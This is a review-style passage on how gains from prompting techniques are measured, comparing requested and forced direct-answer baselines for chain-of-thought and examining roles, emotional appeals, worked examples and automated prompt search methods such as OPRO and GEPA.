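Ariel and colleagues compared the gains of the 29 panel models in all 406 pairs under each baseline. Changing the baseline changed which model gained more in 20% of pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500, 18% on BIG-Bench Hard and 21% on HotpotQA. Some of these changes are between nearly tied models, but 50 of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under each baseline also changed order. Switching to another template while keeping the baseline reordered only 4 to 8% of pairs on the first three benchmarks.

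With no instruction about working, the two baselines gave different orders for 49.8% of GSM8K pairs, as expected if the rankings were unrelated. Multiplying each forced gain by 1 − *w* brought the forced-gain rankings much closer to the requested-gain rankings. The number of pairs in a different order fell from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

The larger models did not behave differently. For these six models, the baselines disagreed on 9 of 45 comparisons across the three main benchmarks. Each size has only one model, though, so this is weak evidence about any trend with size.

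### Claims about large and small models

Wei et al. and Kojima et al. reported in 2022 that chain-of-thought helps large models more than small ones. Ariel et al. tested this on eight series of models, each containing several sizes from one developer and generation. They also fitted a line across all the models to estimate how much more a model gains when its baseline accuracy is 10 points higher.

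| | Over requested baseline | Over forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Series in which gain rose with size: GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Extra gain per 10 points of baseline accuracy: GSM8K | −3.2 | +3.4 |
| MATH-500 | +0.3 | +10.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +3.3 | +8.2 |

More accurate models gained more on all three benchmarks when measured against the forced baseline. Against the requested baseline, their advantage nearly disappeared on MATH-500 and reversed on GSM8K, because many models that could reason well already did so in their direct answers.

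The gap between the two columns of slopes is larger than chance would explain if one treats the models as independent. If one allows for similarities between models of the same family, this is still true on the two mathematics benchmarks but not on BIG-Bench Hard. Each slope on GSM8K is also uncertain, and either could be zero. When the researchers measured capability with an outside index that combines many benchmarks, gains rose with capability under both baselines. The rise was still less steep under the requested baseline, but the difference was clearly more than chance only on BIG-Bench Hard. The requested baseline therefore probably hides some of the advantage of more capable models, but the size of the effect depends on how one measures capability.

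Chain-of-thought rarely made small models worse, contrary to a related claim. The smallest model lost accuracy in at most 3 of the 8 series on any benchmark, under either baseline. Meincke and colleagues found that chain-of-thought most helps models that do not reason unless asked. The requested baseline partly guarantees that result, because a model that already reasons in its baseline has less to gain.

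On BIG-Bench Hard, chain-of-thought raised accuracy more on symbolic tasks than on language tasks under both baselines. The difference was 14.5 points with the requested baseline and 18.2 points with the forced one. This agrees with Sprague and colleagues' well-known main result.

### The five-shot reversal

The same problem affects methods that have nothing to do with reasoning. In five-shot prompting, the model sees five questions with only their answers before it gets the real one. Ariel and colleagues measured what this adds on GSM8K, averaged over the panel:

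- In the requested baseline, the five examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points.
- In the forced baseline, the same examples raised it by 2.87 points.

The models copied the bare-answer format of the examples, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the requested baseline, the examples therefore removed reasoning that had been raising accuracy, and this loss outweighed any benefit they had. The forced baseline had no reasoning to remove. The two measurements ordered 181 of the 406 pairs of models differently, more than twice as many as for chain-of-thought.

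On BIG-Bench Hard, five-shot prompting appeared to add 21.72 points in the requested baseline and 5.65 in the forced one. Most of the 21.72 points came from formatting, because the examples taught the models to put their answers in a box. When the researchers scored answers by content, the gain in the requested baseline was only 1.42 points.

Of the 16 studies that did not constrain the direct answer, four used examples that showed only answers. If such examples nearly stop models from reasoning, they are close to a forced baseline in practice. The chain-of-thought gains that Wei and colleagues measured against such examples are therefore probably less distorted than a gain measured today against a simple request for an answer.

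Built-in reasoning raises the same difficulty. On GSM8K, eight panel models with a reasoning switch averaged 43.1% on forced answers, 56.6% on requested answers and 84.6% with reasoning on. The switch is thus worth 41.5 points or 28.0, and the choice of baseline changed which of two models gained more in 11 of 28 pairs. (Both gains are probably too low, because 11.4% of the replies with reasoning on hit a length limit and counted as wrong.)

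### What the wrong baseline costs

Ariel and colleagues estimated the practical effect of the disagreement by imagining a team that can use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and gives it to those that gain most. They ranked the models on one set of templates and measured the results on templates not used in the ranking.

If the team's ordinary prompt asks for the final answer but the team ranks its models by forced gains, it loses 8.80 points of accuracy per chosen model on GSM8K, 13.08 on MATH-500 and 2.98 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with ranking by requested gains. The best possible choice would have gained 68.93, 56.01 and 26.47 points respectively. A team whose ordinary prompt forces a direct answer loses less by ranking on requested gains, between 2.42 and 3.00 points.

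A team that has only forced gains can avoid most of the loss by multiplying each by 1 − *w*. On MATH-500, this reduced the shortfall relative to the best possible choice from 13.2 points to 0.8. Fifty questions per model are enough to estimate *w* on mathematics. A team that does not know which baseline matches its eventual use can divide a small trial between the two. On all four benchmarks, this did better than the safer of the two single-baseline trials.

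The scenario is somewhat artificial, since few teams ration chain-of-thought among 29 models. A more ordinary rule is to use it wherever the gain exceeds some cutoff. With cutoffs of 2, 5 and 10 points, the two baselines led to different decisions for only 3 to 16% of the models, and the loss never exceeded 2.9 points per model. The decisions rarely differed because most models in the panel gained far more than any of these cutoffs. For a model like Qwen4-Max, the choice of baseline changes the decision at a 5-point or 10-point cutoff, because its measured gain on MATH-500 is 2.7 points with one baseline and 16.0 with the other.

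### Where the correction fails

Counting tokens is a crude way to detect reasoning. On GSM8K, *w* explained 41% of the variation between models in the gap between requested and forced accuracy, while the share of answers in which Claude Opus 5 found a reasoning step explained 66%. The choice of cutoff also matters. With the 16-token cutoff, 48 GSM8K pairs were out of order, compared with 115 at 8 tokens and 21 at 32. The researchers used 16 because it is the limit in the forced baseline, not because it gave the best results.

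The correction did not help on HotpotQA, where the corrected gain misordered 88 pairs and the uncorrected forced gain misordered 84. HotpotQA answers are often long names, so a reply can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only 20% of the replies over that length contained a reasoning step. Raising the threshold to 64 tokens missed 87% of the replies that contained one. There was also little to correct, because chain-of-thought scored on average 0.9 points above the requested baseline and 1.3 points below the forced one.

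Formatting errors made the HotpotQA results worse. In 5.5% of requested answers, the models copied the placeholder from the instruction into the box, usually after giving a real answer, and 20.1% had no usable box. A forced reply avoids both errors because it begins inside the box. The baselines disagreed on 142 pairs with strict scoring and on 84 with content scoring.

The main panel is limited to four English benchmarks and to prompts that asked for a boxed answer. The rewording test covered only mathematics.

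### Forcing a reply changes the model's answers

Forcing a direct answer by writing the start of a model's reply removes written reasoning, but it can also change accuracy for other reasons. One Qwen3.6 model in the panel wrote long answers to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, so forcing had almost no reasoning to remove. Yet its accuracy rose from 36.2% when it was asked for the answer to 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it. Excluding this model, the baselines still disagreed on 17 to 18% of pairs on the three main benchmarks.

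One possible reason for such a rise is the format of the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) took the first token of each reply as the model's choice of option. Beginning the reply with a fixed phrase raised accuracy by 6.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 7.3 for Phi-4, mainly because the most likely next token was then more often an option label. A forced baseline that includes this formatting improvement makes the gain from chain-of-thought look smaller.

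Forcing can also lower accuracy. On three sizes of Qwen3 and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lei and colleagues also tried a stronger control than their strict instruction, a reply that already began with "The answer is" and the opening of a box. Average accuracy in per cent:

| Kind of question | Reasoning off | Plus the strict instruction | Reply begun for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
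| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Free-form mathematics | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 |

Lost reasoning can explain much of the drop in mathematics, but not the drop on yes/no questions. Under the strict instruction, almost no yes/no reply contained a reasoning step, yet accuracy still fell by 9 points when the researchers wrote the start of the reply for the model. Some of that loss comes from scoring, which counted only the first box. The models could continue after the box, and they sometimes reasoned inside it, left it empty or corrected themselves later. Ariel and colleagues' 16-token limit prevents long continuations, but a model can still use those tokens on something other than the answer.

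### Two baselines for two purposes

Neither baseline isolates the effect of written reasoning, but each is well suited to a practical question. Someone whose system already asks Qwen4-Max for the final answer should expect to gain about 2.7 points on problems like those in MATH-500 by asking for step-by-step reasoning instead. The forced gain would mislead them because their users never receive forced answers. However, the requested gain is valid only for the exact request they use. On GSM8K, rewording the one-sentence request changed which model gained more in 13% of model pairs, compared with 1% under the forced baseline.

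Measuring how much a model's accuracy depends on writing things out requires the forced baseline, which gives a gain closer to 16 points for Qwen4-Max. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used this baseline on forecasting questions. It compared the forecast a model gave when made to commit at once with the answer the model most often gave after reasoning freely. The two matched on 67% of the test questions, and on 56% of those from the first quarter of 2026. Reasoning raised accuracy a little, mostly on hard questions that could still be answered. A requested baseline could not have shown this reliably, since the model might have reasoned before giving its "immediate" forecast.

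Researchers may not have a choice of direct answer for the strongest models, because developers can no longer switch off their reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models also return an error if a developer writes the start of their reply, so researchers cannot force a direct answer that way. A 16-token cap would not produce a direct answer either. OpenAI warns that hidden reasoning can use up a length limit before any visible text appears.

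## What do instructions, roles and worked examples add on their own?

An instruction about the answer format often raises measured accuracy, sometimes only because the scoring program can read more of the answers. Worked examples help on some tasks and with some models. Roles, politeness, threats and emotional appeals rarely raise average accuracy by more than one or two percentage points, and some of them lower it. Any of them can still change the answer to a particular question.

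### The parts of an instruction prompt

Suppose a shop sells pens at three for $2 and a customer wants 12. A full instruction prompt for this problem might have six parts:

| Part | Example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | "Work out what the customer pays" | Which question the model answers |
| Answer format | "End with 'Answer:' and a number in digits" | Whether the scoring program finds the answer, and whether the model reasons first |
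| Advice | "Check how many sets the customer needs" | The method, if the model would otherwise have missed that step |
| Role | "You are an accountant" | Tone and layout, and perhaps which knowledge the model draws on |
| Emotional appeal | "This is very important to my career" | Tone and length, and perhaps care |
| Worked examples | Two solved problems of the same kind | Format and method, and how the model understands the task |

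### A right answer that scores zero

Without the format instruction, the model might reply, "Twelve pens make four sets of three, so they cost eight dollars." That is correct, but a program that looks for a number after "Answer:" finds none and marks the reply wrong. With the instruction, the model adds "Answer: 8" after the same sentence, and the program marks it correct.

Let *s* be the share of questions the model solves, and *r* the share of those solutions that the program can read. Then, ignoring wrong answers that the program accepts by accident,

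measured accuracy = *s* × *r*

A model that solves 70% of the questions and writes 80% of its solutions readably (*r* = 80%) scores 56%. A format instruction that raises *r* to 98% raises the score by 12.6 points, to 68.6%. Advice that helps the model solve 75% of the questions adds only 4 points if *r* stays at 80%. Someone who looks only at accuracy would prefer the format instruction and might think it had improved the model's arithmetic.

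Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compare eight prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions. One technique has the model make up three similar problems and solve them before the real one. The prompt asks for an answer in the same format after each of the four, so a program that reads the first answer scores the answer to a made-up problem. The technique scored 52.96% when the researchers read the last answer and 22.50% when they read the first. A direct prompt scored 48.27%, so the technique appears to gain almost 5 points or lose about 26, depending on which answer is scored.

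*RCCM* (2026) reports that cut-off replies lowered a Phi model's accuracy. With a full reasoning prompt and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model got 38 of 60 answers right. When it could answer in a short second call after a cut-off reply, it got 50 right while writing about the same number of tokens in total.

Format instructions can also affect how consistently a model answers. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first report in the Wharton series, put each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is ...", and another left that out. The table shows how many more questions met each standard with the format instruction, in percentage points:

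| Standard for a question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all 100 attempts | +8.6 | +12.1 |
| Right in at least 90 | +5.6 (borderline) | +10.1 |
| Right in at least 51 | +1.5 (not significant) | −1.5 (not significant) |

The instruction hardly changed which questions the models usually got right, but it made their answers more consistent. It may have done so by leading them to answer without reasoning first, which the Wharton team's later report found introduces occasional errors on easy questions. Another possible reason is that the program sometimes can't find an answer in a free-form reply, and one such reply in 100 is enough to fail the strictest standard. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately.

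### Roles

Prompt guides often recommend opening with a role, such as "You are an expert lawyer". *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) was the largest early test of this advice. It tested 162 roles, from lawyer and software engineer to mother and best friend, with nine downloadable models on 2,410 MMLU questions. No role did significantly better than having no role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, scored about 0.4 points higher than roles from other fields.

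Roles affect what models write beyond the effect of rewording a prompt. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 roles with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between the roles than between the rewordings on all seven models and all five sets of questions. But the variation went in both directions, so it is little use to someone who wants higher accuracy.

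Expert roles help on some tasks and hurt on others, which explains some of the conflicting reports about them. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where another model grades answers to open-ended tasks out of 10, expert roles raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding.

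In one of their examples, a model was asked to draft an email requesting feedback on a financial report. Without a role, it wrote a short, plain message that got 7 out of 10. With a writer's role, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points, and got 9. The role improved the layout, which helps someone reading an email but doesn't affect the score on multiple-choice questions, where a program checks only the chosen letter.

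In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert roles usually helped or made no difference, but adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, often lowered accuracy, even for the largest models. An expert title doesn't give a model new knowledge, but a role can make it perform below its ability. In *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, "Act as a Computer Vision Professor" slightly lowered accuracy, while "Act as a Careless Student" cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 40% on a hard exam-style benchmark.

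### Politeness, threats and emotional appeals

In 2023, researchers reported that telling a model how much a task matters could improve its work, and others published 26 principles for writing prompts. The principles combine several kinds of instruction, so a gain from using all of them would not show which kinds helped.

Later tests of emotional wording found small effects. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) added joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure sentences to factual questions. Encouragement written by people raised accuracy by 2.2%, encouragement written by a language model raised it by only 0.6%, and anger lowered it by 0.1%. These are relative changes, so a 2.2% rise from 60% accuracy would add 1.3 points.

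Programming prompts that opened with a threat did slightly worse than a plain request. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) opened prompts with tactics that people use on colleagues, including flattery, a personal favor, promised credit and a warning of "very negative consequences". They tested five downloadable models on 1,055 short programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and 485 repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified).

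On the short problems, the neutral request produced significantly more correct programs than either of two threatening versions, and the threats also led to more security warnings. The effect was small, as the choice of opening explained about 1.5% of the variation that other factors did not explain. No other tactic differed significantly from the neutral request in correctness. On the software repairs, no tactic had a detectable effect on correctness.

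Results on politeness conflict. In their first report, Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". With "Please", the share of questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly in most attempts was about 6 percentage points higher. For GPT-4o, it was about 4 points lower, which could be chance. Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* covers a Penn State study in which rude prompts made GPT-4o more accurate on multiple-choice questions. The researchers thought that more advanced models might ignore tone.

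### Wording and layout

Older studies found that changes irrelevant to the task, such as different separators or spacing, could move accuracy by tens of points. Preet and colleagues cite Sclar and colleagues (2024) among the evidence. Some of that sensitivity probably comes from scoring. Hua and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Spurious Prompts* (2026), argue that rigid answer matching makes models look more sensitive than they are. If a change in layout makes the model write "eight dollars" instead of "8", a strict scoring program marks the correct answer wrong, so measured accuracy can fall sharply even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

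In recent work, averages across models vary less with wording. *PILAPS* (2026) tested eight models in two languages on what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Average scores differed by only 0.26 points across three plain wordings of the task, which is well within chance, and by 1.52 points across wordings of a chain-of-thought prompt. Averages can hide larger swings in individual models, though. In *Promptception*, a simple rephrasing shifted the accuracy of commercial models by up to 15%.

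### Worked examples

A worked example can show the model several things at once, including the answer format, so it is hard to tell which of them causes its effect. Ariel and colleagues found that five examples with answers but no reasoning could even lower accuracy by making models less likely to reason.

Code offers a cleaner test because the scoring program runs the result. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, had three pairs of older and newer models write 195 Python functions from real projects, three times each. A function counted as correct if it passed its tests. The paper gives changes relative to the plain instruction. Converted to percentage points, the average gains are:

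| Model | Plain instruction | Two examples | "Step by step" | Examples of right and wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 36.9% | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7% | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Mistral Large | 40.7% | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9% | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4% | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 |

Both prompts with examples raised accuracy on five of the six models, while asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only Mistral 7B. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that prompting techniques "age" differently in each family of models, and that newer GPT models need them less. The evidence for that is thin, because the gains from two examples on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o differ by six functions out of 195.

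Their study repeats part of an earlier one by Khojah and colleagues. On the same 195 functions, GPT-4o's pass rate with the plain instruction was 47.7% in the original and 42.3% in the repeat. With two examples, it was 51.6% and 43.6%. The average drop of 6.5 points is larger than any gain in the table, so comparing a technique's score in one paper with a baseline from another reveals little about the technique's effect.

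Khojah and colleagues also found that function signatures had a significant effect on correctness, while roles did not. A signature specifies which arguments the function should accept. Without it, a model can write sound logic that fails because the tests pass the arguments in a different form.

Adding hundreds of examples to a prompt brings little further gain in accuracy. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), prompts with 200 examples averaged 77.83% accuracy, but the highest single score, 90.0% on BoolQ, came from a prompt with none. Going from 200 examples to 300 raised accuracy on a direction-following task from 69.5% to 71.5%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.219 for this gain, which would result if only six answers changed, five from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

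### Eight techniques on the same questions

Preet and colleagues ran their eight techniques, one of them the direct prompt, on ten multiple-choice sets with about 4,300 questions in all. They gave the model up to three attempts to produce a readable answer, so the gains should mostly reflect better answers. The table shows gains over the direct prompt, in points:

| Technique | Eight models without built-in reasoning | Four reasoning models |
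|---|---|---|
| Make up and solve similar problems first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Make a plan, then follow it | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Think step by step "as a reliability engineer" | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Reason step by step from the particular field | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Write a background document first | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Repeat the question | −1.15 | −0.39 |

The direct prompt scored 48.27% on the first group and 70.84% on the second. All five prompts that ask for reasoning improved accuracy on the first group, and the differences between them were not significant. Adding the engineer's role to the plain request gave no further improvement. On the reasoning models, the only significant effect was a drop in accuracy when the model wrote a background document, perhaps because it then relied on a text that may contain errors.

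The direct prompt is a requested baseline, so the gain of about 4 points in the first group may be an underestimate.

With the direct prompt, turning on built-in reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 points, from 61.20% to 73.94%, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.10 points. Then raising the reasoning allowance eightfold added 0.48 to 2.10 points on four models, which on average used at most a fifth of the larger allowance. These models are no longer current, and users of today's flagship models get the gain from built-in reasoning by default.

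### Effects that cancel in the average

A prompt may change many answers without changing average accuracy. In the first Wharton report, GPT-4o got one question right 61 percentage points more often with one of two wordings, "Please" or "I order", than with the other. On another question, the other wording did better by 63 points. With 100 attempts per wording, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 15 points on a given question. These effects are real, but they largely cancelled out over the 198 questions. *RCCM* describes the same pattern for reasoning prompts, which can correct some answers and spoil others while average accuracy stays the same.

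Zheng and colleagues found that using the best of their 162 roles for each question would raise accuracy significantly, but they needed the answers to know which role was best. When they trained programs to predict the best role in advance, most did only slightly better than picking one at random, and on the largest Qwen model they did worse than random.

Luck could produce much of that apparent potential. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right under each role, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten roles gets it right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, even though no role is better than any other. With 162 roles, that chance is nearly 100%.

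The more repeatable gains come from parts of a prompt that give the model something it lacks: the format the scoring program expects, the arguments a test will use, an example of an unclear task, or a request to reason if the model doesn't do so without being asked. A role or an emotional appeal adds nothing of that kind, so if one raises accuracy on a small set of questions, much of the gain will probably disappear on new ones.

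## How does automated prompt search work, and how is its gain reported?

Automated prompt search replaces manual trial and error with a program that scores many candidate prompts and keeps the best. Researchers report how much the chosen prompt improves on another, often the seed prompt that started the search. The seed may be a one-line instruction, a request to reason step by step, or an empty prompt. In one well-known search from 2023, the same final prompt beat "Let's think step by step" by 8 points and an empty prompt by 46.

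### The common loop

The search in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* is typical. It starts with a base prompt for the task and then runs as follows:

1. The model answers a set of training questions with the current prompt.
2. The program collects the wrong answers.
3. A second model receives the current prompt and these failures, and writes several revised prompts.
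4. The program scores the revisions on separate validation questions and keeps the best.
5. After at most three rounds, the surviving prompt answers the test questions.

Suppose the seed prompt gets 30 of 50 validation questions right and three revisions get 29, 33 and 36. The search then revises the prompt that got 36, and keeps it if no new revision scores higher. Its 72% is probably a little too high, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so the final measurement needs new questions.

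Most methods score the seed prompt alongside its revisions and return the seed if no revision does better, so a search can end without a new prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) studied searches for prompts that help the worst-scoring group of inputs. On sentence pairs from MultiNLI, five runs of a method called GEPA returned the seed unchanged and four found a new prompt.

Search methods differ mainly in what the prompt-writing model gets to see and in which candidates survive.

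### APE: draft many prompts and keep one

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) needs no starting prompt. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) showed a model five questions with their answers and asked what instruction would produce those answers. They generated about 50 instructions this way, scored each on a sample of training questions, tested the promising ones on more questions, and kept the one that scored highest. They also tried further rounds in which the model paraphrased the best instructions, but this added so little that they left it out by default.

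APE was compared with instructions written by people and with an earlier method that drafts an instruction without testing alternatives. On 24 small language tasks, such as forming plurals, APE's typical accuracy was 81.0%, against 74.9% for the human instructions. Both used instruction prompts, so the difference does not include any gain from reasoning.

In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) solve problems with the chain-of-thought prompt "Let's think step by step" and kept the correct solutions. They then searched for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made those solutions as likely as possible. The best phrase was an instruction to work the problem out "in a step by step way" to be sure of the right answer. It raised accuracy from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith.

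### OPRO: show the model its earlier scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, in which a language model writes new prompts based on earlier ones and their scores. At each step, the model receives the 20 best prompts so far with their training accuracies, ordered from worst to best, and three example questions. It writes eight new prompts, and the program scores them and adds the best to the list. The GSM8K search ran for up to 200 steps and used the same set of about 260 training questions throughout.

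One search used Google's PaLM 2-L, which had no training in following instructions, to answer the questions. It started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training questions. By step 6 it had reached 78.2% with "Let's do the math!" The winner appeared at step 107: "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Test accuracy for this and other phrases, each placed at the start of the model's answer:

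| Phrase | Origin | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.0% |
| APE's "step by step way" phrase | Searched for GPT-3 | 58.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | Seed | 60.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | Kojima and colleagues | 71.8% |
| "Take a deep breath..." | Searched for PaLM 2-L | 80.2% |

The phrase that APE found beat "Let's think step by step" by 2.3 points on GPT-3 but scored 13 points lower than it on PaLM 2-L, so searched prompts can be specific to the model they were tuned on. Yang and colleagues' 80.2% is also slightly inflated, because they published the prompt that scored highest on the test questions.

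The deep-breath prompt is now mostly of historical interest. It helped a 2023 model that seldom reasoned unless prompted to. Newer models often reason through mathematics without being asked, so a better-worded request can add little.

### MIPROv2: choose instructions and examples together

MIPROv2 is the version of a method called MIPRO in DSPy, a toolkit for building programs out of calls to language models. Such a program might call a model once to write a search query and again to answer the question. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, describe three steps:

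1. **Make worked examples.** The program runs on training questions, and the search saves the full record of each run that ended in a right answer.
2. **Draft instructions.** A second model writes candidates after reading summaries of the data and the program, along with some of the saved examples.
3. **Search the combinations.** With 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each of two calls, there are 18⁴ = 104,976 combinations. A statistical model predicts which are promising from the ones tried so far. Each trial uses a small random batch of questions, and the combinations with the best averages get a full evaluation.

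The search starts from a program with a simple seed instruction, and the researchers compared it with that unoptimised program and with other searches. These are some of their test accuracies for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

| Task | Unoptimised | Instructions only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with nested negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
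| HotpotQA with extra format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris flowers, misspelled seed | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Iris flowers, corrected seed | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Worked examples accounted for most of the gain on most tasks. Instructions found by search mattered more when the task had rules that a few examples could not convey, as in the HotpotQA variant where the answer format depended on the type of answer.

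The results also depend on flaws in the seed. The Iris seed misspelled a flower's name by accident, and the researchers kept that version as a test. Instruction search gained 24.7 points when it started from the misspelled seed and lost 4.5 when it started from the corrected one. Heart disease is a yes/no task on which random guessing would score about 50%, so the unoptimised score of 26.8% suggests a problem beyond a lack of medical knowledge. Much of the 47-point gain may come from fixing that problem. The negation and Iris programs asked for reasoning from the start, so their gains don't include the usual gain from adding chain-of-thought.

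### GEPA: learn from failures and keep specialists

GEPA improves instructions without adding worked examples. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a pool that contains only the seed program. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three training questions. It records the reasoning and any feedback on what went wrong, such as which documents a search failed to find.
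2. A second model reads the prompt, the records and the feedback, and writes a new prompt. The researchers tell it to include facts about the task and any strategy that worked.
3. If the new prompt does better on those three questions, it joins the pool and answers all the validation questions.
4. The program chooses which prompt to revise next, favouring those that do best on the most validation questions.

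Step 4 keeps a prompt that does badly on average but solves something the others can't. Suppose prompt A answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly, B answers 1 and 2, and C answers only 4. A method that always revises the best prompt would ignore C. GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every question, and picks A to revise with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this rule gained 12.4 points over the seed program, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

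One seed prompt, for a program that summarises one Wikipedia article and then looks up a second, was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The prompt that GEPA found runs to about a page. It explains, for instance, that if the first article gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the whole region, the next search should be for the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the unoptimised program, with MIPROv2 and two other searches, and with reinforcement learning that changes the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 53.0% for the unoptimised program, 58.7% for MIPROv2 and 65.2% for GEPA. GEPA's largest gain was 31 points on HotpotQA, where the program started with one-line seed prompts like the one above. On the two mathematics benchmarks, where the unoptimised program already reasoned step by step,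 GEPA gained 10.0 and 5.9 points.

The abstract also reports that GEPA leads MIPROv2 by 12 points on AIME 2025. This result is for Qwen3 8B, which scored 32.0% with GEPA's prompt and 20.0% with MIPROv2's. The unoptimised program scored 27.3%, so GEPA's prompt raised the score by 4.7 points and MIPROv2's lowered it by 7.3.

### What a reported gain contains

If a search starts from a prompt that gets a direct answer and ends with one that asks for reasoning, its gain includes the ordinary benefit of chain-of-thought. Let *S* be the accuracy of the searched prompt, *C* that of a plain chain-of-thought prompt and *D* that of the direct answer. Then

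*S* − *D* = (*S* − *C*) + (*C* − *D*)

The first bracket is the accuracy the search added beyond a request that anyone could have typed. The second is the chain-of-thought gain, which needs no search. All three accuracies must be measured with the same model, questions and scoring rule. Either bracket can be negative.

The published GSM8K results for APE and OPRO allow the calculation:

| Search and model | *D* | *C* | *S* | Total gain | Beyond chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought gain |
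|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE, text-davinci-002 | 10.4 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 2.3 | 30.3 |
| OPRO, PaLM 2-L | 34.0 | 71.8 | 80.2 | 46.2 | 8.4 | 37.8 |
| OPRO, text-bison | 56.8 | 64.4 | 68.5 | 11.7 | 4.1 | 7.6 |

For OPRO, *D* is the accuracy with no added phrase, so the model may sometimes have reasoned without being prompted to. That probably happened more often with text-bison, a PaLM 2 model trained to follow instructions, which would help explain why its chain-of-thought gain is much smaller.

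Neither team presented the total as its result. Yang and colleagues reported an advantage of up to 8% on GSM8K over prompts designed by people, which matches the 8.4-point gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, where OPRO started from an empty prompt, they reported that with PaLM 2-L the searched prompts beat the empty prompt by more than 5 points on 20 of 23 tasks, and beat "Let's think step by step" by that margin on 19. Readers may be misled when a paper gives only the total, or when someone quotes a gain without its baseline.

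### A worked example: RIOT

The same subtraction works with any intermediate prompt. *RIOT* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a search that writes three revisions of a prompt at each step and keeps the one whose wording is least predictable to a language model. The search then merges that revision with sentences from the previous prompt to avoid losing useful instructions. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the questions. Each task had 20 training and 20 validation questions.

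Every search in the study started from a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. For GSM8K, this named the task, told the model to think step by step and specified the form of the last line. The table gives accuracies in per cent and RIOT's gains in points:

| Task (test questions) | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Best few-shot prompt | RIOT | Gain over zero-shot | Gain over few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
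| GSM8K (100) | 60.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 21.0 | 7.8 |
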